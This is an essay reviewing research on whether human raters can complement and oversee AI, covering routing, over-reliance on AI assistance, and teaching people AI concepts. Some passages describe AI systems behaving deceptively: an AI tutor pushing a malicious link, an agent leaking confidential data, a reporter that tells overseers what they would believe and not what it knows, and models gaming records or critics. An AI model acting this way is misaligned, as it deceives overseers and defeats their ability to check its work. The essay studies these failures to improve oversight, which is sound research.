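| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
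|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. It occurred even though the screen warned that the verdict might be incorrect and raters were offered a bonus worth an hour's pay for accuracy. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. Showing only the verdict lowered their accuracy by less, and that drop could have been due to chance.

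Search results and quotations were the only assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. An AI can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so its evidence may be useful even when its verdict is wrong. Another group saw one AI argument for each verdict, as in a debate, and did about as well as people with no assistance. They may have ignored the arguments because they were twice as long as anything the other groups had to read.

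In a follow-up, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence and used majority votes, which raised routing to 91.3%. Practice may explain much of the improvement, because earlier participants could return. Individual raters in this follow-up judged 75.1% of the 280 sentences correctly. In a later round, practised raters with no assistance reached 74.1%, and the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, still lowered their accuracy, to 70.0%.

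### A gain of four items

Fact-checking might have been an unusually favourable task. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions about science, facts, long stories, logic puzzles and deception. For the deception questions, raters read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The researchers recruited 420 online raters and used GPT-5-mini as the AI. After leaving out one set of questions that was too easy for the AI and using part of the rest to tune the routing, they had 952 questions for the test.

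On these items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or four items, and the study was far too small to rule out luck.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 390 | 85 |
| Raters wrong | 266 | 211 |

The raters were right and the AI wrong on only 85 items, or 8.9%, so an oracle choosing between them could have gained no more than that over the AI alone. The routing rule sent just nine of the 85 to the raters. The AI's confidence averaged 70% on the other 76, so nothing marked them as doubtful. Even the best confidence threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have raised accuracy to only 69.5%.

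The deception questions made up 19% of the test but 28 of the 85 items. On these questions, the AI's confidence was no higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, so it was useless for routing. Yet the errors seemed to follow a pattern. In one set of conversations, raters caught an AI steering the user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links disguised as educational material. Both had read the same text, so this difference fits premise 2, that people and AI err differently because they represent the task differently. But the cases were few, and Xu and colleagues identified the pattern only after seeing the results.

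The researchers also tested two kinds of assistance on 122 items for which the AI had low confidence. In one, raters saw the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI was right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% where the AI was wrong, though the 19.3% to 24.6% difference could be chance. The researchers describe the raters as over-reliant because they often adopted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong. But the raters were no worse at catching the AI's errors than people without assistance, so the evidence of harm is weaker than in the fact-checking study.

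In the other kind of assistance, GPT-5-mini broke each question into subtasks, answered them, and asked raters for help with those it was unsure about. It then wrote the final answer itself. This helped with questions that chained several facts, because a rater could look up each fact separately. But the method failed on all 17 deception items, of which the AI alone had got 14 right and unassisted raters nine.

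In one case, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

Jain later left Google DeepMind to help start Sampura Research, a nonprofit that develops ways for people and AI to oversee AI together. Its researchers led the largest of the three studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Tasks included deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, and which of two AI replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item under each condition,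 and the researchers compared their most common answer with the answers of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

They define three quantities:

opportunity = share of items on which the raters are right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of items on which the raters are wrong and the AI is right

oracle accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and unassisted raters on 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so the oracle's accuracy is

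65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

Adding the risk to the raters' accuracy gives the same result (62.5% + 15.5% = 78%). The oracle's advantage over the better source is always the smaller of opportunity and risk, here 12.7 points.

If the raters' and Sonnet's errors had been independent, raters would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 21.7% of the items (0.625 × 0.347), and both would have been wrong on 13.0%. Both were actually wrong on 22.0%, which reduced the share of items on which raters could have corrected Sonnet by nine percentage points.

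Even so, people added more than a second AI would have. On the test items, the raters' errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). An oracle choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached 74.9% accuracy. Replacing either model with the raters would have raised this to at least 78.1%, although the raters were no more accurate than Gemini. This is consistent with other studies in which AI judges were similar to each other.

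The opportunity would be smaller for overseers working on easier tasks than the ones the researchers chose. They excluded tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, since a nearly perfect AI leaves little for people to correct. That ruled out several otherwise suitable tests, including one for hidden flaws in computer code, on which the model scored 95.8%.

### Better answers, fewer errors caught

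Shi and colleagues then tested versions of the assistance that Xu and colleagues had used. With Sonnet's help, raters saw up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order without confidence scores, to discourage raters from simply accepting the AI's top answer. With Gemini's help, raters worked through subtasks, many of which the model had already filled in, and then reviewed a final answer.

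Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini got wrong. The next table gives these results as correct human answers per 1,000 items.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
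| Sonnet: no assistance | 498 | 127 | 625 | 780 |
| Sonnet: candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 | 724 |
| Gemini: no assistance | 493 | 132 | 625 | 766 |
| Gemini: subtasks | 565 | 80 | 645 | 714 |

With subtasks, raters gave 72 more correct answers on items that Gemini had right and 52 fewer on items it had wrong, so their overall accuracy rose by two percentage points. But the added answers only repeated Gemini's, while each lost answer would have corrected one of its errors. An oracle choosing between the raters' answers and Gemini's would therefore have done better with the unassisted raters, even though they were less accurate. Unique human knowledge was lost again, this time among people whose job was to check AI.

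Raters who agree with the AI more often raise fewer false alarms. Without assistance, raters contradicted Gemini wrongly on 141 of the 1,000 items and rightly on 132. With subtasks, they contradicted it wrongly on 69 and rightly on 80. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed error, the assisted raters are slightly better overseers.

In much oversight, though, a missed error is far worse than a false alarm. Unassisted raters rejected 89.7% of detailed plans that would have made the household robot do something unsafe. They rejected 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. With this help, they also became better at approving safe plans, but most people would accept some unnecessary refusals to avoid letting a robot start a fire.

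High team accuracy can hide the same pattern. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone answered slightly more than a third correctly, and an oracle picking the best AI on the team for each question would have answered about three quarters correctly. The teams were clearly complementary, yet only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AI responses. Most of their success came from people replacing a wrong guess with a correct AI answer. This works well for answering questions, but an overseer also has to cope when all the AIs are wrong.

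One conversation that Shi and colleagues examined shows how assistance can mislead raters. A user asked an AI which of two statements about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the AI's answer assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI said it had no information about it. All three unassisted raters recognised this reply as deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the reply was truthful, though it also listed the correct reading as an alternative. Two of the three assisted raters chose Sonnet's preferred answer.

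These comparisons don't prove that assistance caused the decline. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so one group might have contained worse raters. But worse raters should also have done worse where the AI was right, and the assisted groups did better there. That combination is harder to explain without the assistance.

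The comparison between the two methods is less secure because only Sonnet supplied candidate answers and only Gemini supplied subtasks, so any difference could be due to the model rather than the method. Also, both models could search the web when they answered some of the factual questions alone, but not when they assisted raters, so the advice raters saw may have differed from the model's own answer. This probably contributed to the worst result for candidate answers, a fall of 26.3 points on one set of factual questions.

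All three studies used crowd workers, who had little reason to resist advice on subjects they didn't know. Specialists might defer less and catch different errors. The answer keys were also imperfect. In one case, an AI agent had sent out confidential data but was apparently labeled innocent because its hidden task had failed. A rater who correctly agreed with the AI's warning about that agent would be marked wrong.

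### Why routing couldn't recover the gain

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of raters with a model. For each, they chose the routing rule that did best on the test items, which no real user could do. Even so, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. When all the test items were pooled, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted raters gained about one point, reaching 68.0%, while the oracle would have reached 79.1%.

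Routing by confidence works only if right answers tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Using the level of agreement among the three human raters to pick the right answer worked 64% of the time.

The errors that most need a human overseer may be the hardest to route to one. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked, while the raters all agreed on the right answer. The rule broke the tie in the AI's favour and so chose the wrong answer. Another rule learned to choose Gemini every time, so it missed all 418 items on which the raters could have corrected Gemini.

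Knowledge from the earlier study didn't help much either. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found into written instructions, such as sending signs of social manipulation to people and signs of technical sabotage to the AI. A language model used these instructions to decide who should answer each question. Averaged over the eight datasets, this method did about one point worse than the AI alone. Evidently, an overseer's mental model of where an AI fails can be accurate for one set of tasks but of little use for another.

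Combining routing with assistance didn't solve the problem, because routing kept most of the harm from assistance and lost most of the benefit. The routing rule already chose the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of items, so it gained little from raters who had become better at agreeing with a correct AI. On the rest, it needed raters who could correct the AI. With candidate answers, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate on items the AI got wrong than with unassisted raters. With subtasks, it was 1.7 points less accurate, which could be chance.

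### Answers, subtasks or evidence?

The fact-checking experiment is the clearest test of which kind of sharing does harm. Two groups had the same kind of evidence, but the group that also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse where the AI was wrong, so the harm came from sharing those. Deference to the AI is enough to explain this, as in the experiment with 100 images.

Offering several answers doesn't seem to prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% when judging which reply a user had preferred. Raters weren't told which answer Sonnet favoured, but the reasons it gave may have revealed it. Or the items may have been hard ones that led people and Sonnet to the same wrong answer.

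Subtasks come closer to sharing a representation, because they show a person how the AI divides up the problem. But they usually also showed its answers. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks before the raters saw them. Xu and colleagues suggest that subtasks avoided over-reliance in their study because raters didn't see the model's answers, but their interface displayed them. So neither study can separate the effect of how the AI divides the task from the effect of its answers.

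Individual cases suggest that dividing a question into subtasks can itself do harm. In one case, raters had to name a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's own answer was correct, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each subtask supplied a different fact as its starting point, which led the raters to three different wrong directors.

The gardening conversation shows a more serious failure, because the AI's representation of the task omitted the goal. People and the AI shared a detailed list of subtasks but no longer shared the question they were supposed to answer. Since GPT-5-mini wrote the final answers, we can't tell whether the raters had also stopped thinking about deception. But the conversation shows that an overseer can keep a different representation and still lose the chance to use it.

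Sharing evidence did the least damage. In the overlap model, a person who has more of the AI's evidence has less to gain from its advice, but this matters little when the AI's verdict has already been set aside and the case routed to a person. The raters in the fact-checking study gained information and showed no sign of losing their ability to disagree, so sharing evidence, at least, didn't remove the differences that sharing removes according to premise 3. Shi and colleagues recommend trying evidence-based assistance on their tasks and asking raters for a judgement before they see any advice.

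Evidence may be harder to share safely outside fact-checking, because someone has to decide what is relevant. A web page about vitamin C is relevant to a claim about strawberries no matter who finds it. But in a long record of an AI agent's behaviour, what counts as evidence depends on how the assistant interprets the record. If an assistant had taken the tutor's conversation to be about gardening, it could have quoted it accurately but shown the rater only the passages about weeds.

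## What changes when the AI outperforms its overseers?

In the largest of those oversight studies, the raters were almost as accurate as the AI they were checking, partly because the researchers had left out tasks that are easy for AI. AI is now far ahead of people on many tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

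A gap this wide leaves a doctor little to add. If the doctor's errors and the system's were independent, the doctor alone would be right on about 6% of the hard cases (0.36 × 0.17), and the system alone on 53% (0.83 × 0.64). An oracle that always chose the right answer when either had it would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. But when only one of them was right, it would be the doctor about one time in ten, and anyone other than an oracle would have to recognise those cases. In the medical studies so far, people's and AI's errors were positively correlated, which would make cases where only the doctor is right rarer still.

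### Where people still have an edge

People are still better than AI at some things, most clearly visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

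The gap is larger on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. *HumanSightBench* includes only questions that three people independently answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of those that involved counting.

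Both benchmarks exaggerate people's advantage because their makers filtered out questions that AI reliably gets right. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered, and Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The results therefore show that people can still correct AI on some visual tasks, but they don't show how often AI would need correcting.

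A second AI may be a poor substitute for a person on visual reasoning tasks, because it may fail for the same reasons as the first. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on these tasks and traced 53% of them to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

People have visual weaknesses too. *FlowBench* (2026) asks about a scene after something in it has moved. People correctly answered 87.2% of the questions that compared objects but only 71.3% of those that required judging a distance. Leading models did better on the distance questions. Most human errors came from failing to mentally update the scene. The comparison between people and models is rough because they answered different subsets of the questions, but it suggests that each could correct the other.

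People may also be better at judging research on AI safety, which would matter more for oversight. In TASTE, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, models tried to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

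With 92 pairs, even a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. But the test treated the experts' opinions as the right answers, so a model that understood safety better than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The test shows that models don't yet share the experts' judgement, but nobody can tell whether that judgement is correct until someone has tried the proposals.

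### Will human input stop mattering?

One view is that these advantages are temporary and that people will eventually have nothing to add. The mathematics partly supports this, because mixed pairs beat pairs of machines only when the person and the machine are about equally accurate, and people who double-count shared evidence do worse than an AI working alone once the AI is accurate enough. A person who stays involved can also make results worse. In the hard diagnostic cases discussed earlier, suppose a doctor overrules the system in a tenth of the cases where exactly one of them is right, without being able to tell which one. The doctor would correct the system's errors in about 0.6% of all cases and introduce new errors in 5.3%.

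This argument is weak because it compares averages. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, but only 70 of the 100 that involve counting. A person who gets 95 of those 100 right would raise the total to 975 by taking them over, even if they do very badly on the other 900. This works because anyone can see in advance which cases involve counting. The raters who caught deceptive AI in the oversight studies also had an advantage, but nobody found a reliable way to predict which cases needed them.

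Areas where human input still helps can disappear quickly. Kelly and colleagues calibrated their questions on the models of May and June 2026, and by November the best models got nearly all of them right on a single try. But doctors have evidence that no image or text contains, such as what they learn by examining the patient, and a more capable model doesn't automatically get access to it. I therefore expect the value of human input to fade most slowly where people have evidence the model lacks.

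Even if people stopped improving the answers, a hospital might still keep a doctor involved to notice when the system starts to fail. The other two positions concern how people could notice such failures once the AI outperforms them.

### Letting AI think unlike people

In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026) argues that AI should be free to represent the world in its own way. At or below human level, a system's resemblance to people is a useful sign of competence. For example, a robot that walks like a human is probably walking well. Above that level, Cheung thinks, making a system process information exactly as people do would limit it to what people can achieve.

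Cheung's main example is Move 37, from the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. There was about a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would have chosen it. Commentators found the move bizarre, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. A program trained to play the moves a master expects would not have found it.

The gains that Muttenthaler and colleagues got from human-like training don't contradict this, because those gains were clearest on photographs where people were still worth imitating. Cheung also accepts that a model meant to explain the brain should resemble it. For other systems, he wants to ask whether a model achieves what we care about, such as cures and discoveries, instead of whether it thinks like us. He accepts premise 3 of the original argument, that sharing representations would remove the AI's advantage, but denies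 premise 4, that oversight needs shared representations.

Go is the ideal case for this proposal, because the rules determine who has won. Nobody had to understand Move 37 to see that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check are similar. A new drug is harder to evaluate, since a trial may take years, but at the end doctors can count how many patients recovered.

Other outcomes are much harder to observe, such as how candidates rejected by hiring software would have performed. Someone who approves a plan for controlling a more powerful AI may learn that the plan was bad only when it fails, when it may be too late to correct. For work like this, people have to judge the reasons for a proposal because they can't wait for its results. Cheung offers no method for such cases.

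An outcome can also look good without being good. People see results through cameras, test scores and reports, so a system rewarded for results may learn to make those records look good without achieving the results themselves. This becomes harder for overseers to notice as the system grows more capable and its methods become stranger.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If people can't judge an AI's reasons because they lack its concepts, they could try to learn those concepts. The best evidence that this is possible comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of its representations nevertheless corresponded to human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery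 and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero's network encodes each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to another list, v, and that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (written v · z) measures how strongly the concept is present. To find v, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered and rejected. They looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute values such that

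v · z(preferred line, move t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, move t) for every move t.

Keeping the total small leaves most entries at zero, which makes the concept simpler. The inequality reverses for a concept that AlphaZero avoids, such as a plan that loses a piece.

This produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet have it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not capture those concepts consistently better than grandmasters' games did.

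The four grandmasters received no verbal explanation of the concepts. Each proposed moves for four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then saw the lines AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They were not told which puzzles belonged together. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the paper, thanks the four: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

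In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour matters because the pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which allows White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

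Together, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another barely improved, from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because it had only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The lessons may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, although grandmasters do that anyway. The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidate concepts, keeping only those that another network could learn.

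The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured how much more the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero. That is a fair measure of learning in chess, where AlphaZero is far stronger than any person. But it can't show whether players who learn AlphaZero's concepts get better at catching its mistakes or start to share them, which matters for oversight. Testing this would require positions in which AlphaZero is known to be wrong.

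Some differences between AlphaZero and people may reflect different training and playing conditions rather than different knowledge. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so it plays as if its opponent were perfect, and that its training didn't reward quick wins. Grandmasters play tired people under time limits. They often simplify a winning position to avoid errors, or complicate a drawn one in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. A grandmaster who understands AlphaZero's move may therefore have good reasons to play a different one.

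### New words for unfamiliar concepts

Chess players can learn an AI's concepts from examples because they already study that way. In other fields, people may need to talk about those concepts before they can learn them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn.

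Hewitt and colleagues think that familiar words mislead researchers. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. A good new word would be precise enough to be informative but general enough to use often. It could also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

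A language model turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it. In a modest demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a model's vocabulary and trained only the lists for those words. One word controlled how long the model's answers were, and another made them more varied. A third stood for answers the model rates highly, and using it in prompts helped the researchers see what those answers are like.

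The first two words help people give the AI instructions, and only the third helps them understand it. The researchers admit that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. A radiologist could learn to ask software for scans that score highly on an unfamiliar concept long before working out what those scans have in common. Still, a shared word lets the person and the AI refer to the same thing while each keeps its own way of encoding it, which is what compatible representations require.

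Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts is likely to widen as machines pass human ability, since a system that can do what nobody else can must be using something that people lack. They are replying to the objection that all this will become unnecessary because larger models will come to share people's concepts on their own. The gap may have narrowed, they say, while machines were still approaching human ability. If they are right, people will have to keep learning just to keep communicating with AI. Schut and colleagues chose champions because the newest concepts were most likely to be just within their reach. Fewer and fewer people may be able to learn such concepts, and those few would have to oversee the AI on behalf of everyone else.

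### When the AI's answer is what a person would believe

New words and concepts help only if the AI uses them to convey what it has worked out. In the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why training may not make it do so. They imagine a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences and can predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The owners choose a sequence for which the predicted video shows the diamond still in place.

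But a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI may have to represent the theft and the picture somewhere in its internal state. The owners, who see only the video, would think the diamond was still there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call information like this latent knowledge, and ask how people could access it.

The obvious method is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. One, the direct translator, answers from the AI's own representation of the diamond. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person who saw the video would believe and reports that.

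In every training case the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers. They differ only when the video would fool a person, and those are the cases the owners built the reporter for. The problem gets worse if people mislabelled some training cases because the video misled them. With 1% of cases mislabelled this way, the direct translator would lose marks on those cases, while a perfect human simulator would get full marks.

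Better instruments would help but wouldn't remove the problem. With a second camera, a thief would have to deceive both, but the human simulator would still predict what a person with two cameras would believe. Another option is to favour reporters that need little computation, because simulating a person takes a lot. But if the AI represents the world very differently from people, translating its concepts into human ones could take even more.

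Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider having AI improve people's understanding until they can follow what it is doing, much as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters. They object that training may produce knowledge that people could not reach by anything resembling scientific reasoning, so the lessons would always lag behind what the AI knows. Because they want a method that works even in the worst case, the mere possibility of such an AI counts against this approach. They don't claim that most systems will behave like the human simulator, and the AlphaZero result suggests that at least some superhuman concepts can be taught.

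This is the hardest case for the view that compatible representations are enough for oversight. A human simulator has the same expectations as the owners in every case the owners can check, but its answers add nothing to what they already believe. In the overlap model, the overlap is complete and the reporter's answer has no marginal value. An owner who treated that answer as independent confirmation would be worse off than one who had no reporter and stayed suspicious of the camera.

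Overseers cannot just read an AI's written reasoning instead. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to how models reach their answers. Researchers can examine internal representations directly, as Schut and colleagues did. But Schut and colleagues could check whether their findings improved another network's play, and the owners of the vault have no comparable test.

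### Criticism from someone who can't solve the problem

An overseer can point out what looks wrong and leave the AI to fix it, without extracting what the AI knows. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of language models. A strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic could simply suggest that the answer had overlooked a condition or that a special case needed checking, without solving the problem or finding the exact error.

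The table shows the strong model's accuracy with and without criticism. The last two columns give the share of problems with at least one right answer among 16 plain answers or eight revised ones. The counts differ because each revised answer takes the strong model two attempts.

| | One answer | One revised answer | 16 answers | Eight revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
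| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

Criticism greatly improved instruction following. It helped only a little in science, and in mathematics the benefit disappeared after accounting for the extra work. Still, the mathematics critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself, and its criticism did not reduce the stronger model's accuracy to that level. If the critic had instead supplied answers for someone to combine with the strong model's, it would have had little to contribute because it was so much less accurate. A critic can be useful without comparable accuracy because the strong model already has the knowledge, and the criticism only has to prompt the model to use it.

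Bad criticism can cancel the benefit. When the researchers reused criticism that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the share of science questions with at least one right answer in 16 fell to 83.3%, slightly below the result with no criticism. The share rose to 92.4% when they reused criticism that had corrected a wrong answer.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to behave as if they had received good criticism. Accuracy at following instructions rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers used only criticism for which the revised answer was correct, so they needed to know the right answers, which overseers of a superhuman AI often wouldn't know.

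The study also didn't test whether the strong model would have improved as much if asked to check its own work, so it's unclear how much the critic contributed. The critics were AI models, and people might do better where they notice things that models miss. Someone who sees that a model has miscounted the mugs in a picture can tell it to look again at the back row without knowing how it processes images, but the same person might have nothing useful to suggest on a hard proof.

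Weak critics can't solve the problem of the vault, though, because an owner looking at a convincing video of the diamond has nothing to criticise. The method also relies on the strong model using criticism to find the right answer. A model that had learned to satisfy its critic could instead keep revising until the only faults left were ones the critic couldn't see, and the critic would then approve the answer. Jin and colleagues would probably have noticed this on their tasks, where they could mark the final answers, but overseers who can't mark the answers would have only the critic's approval to go by.
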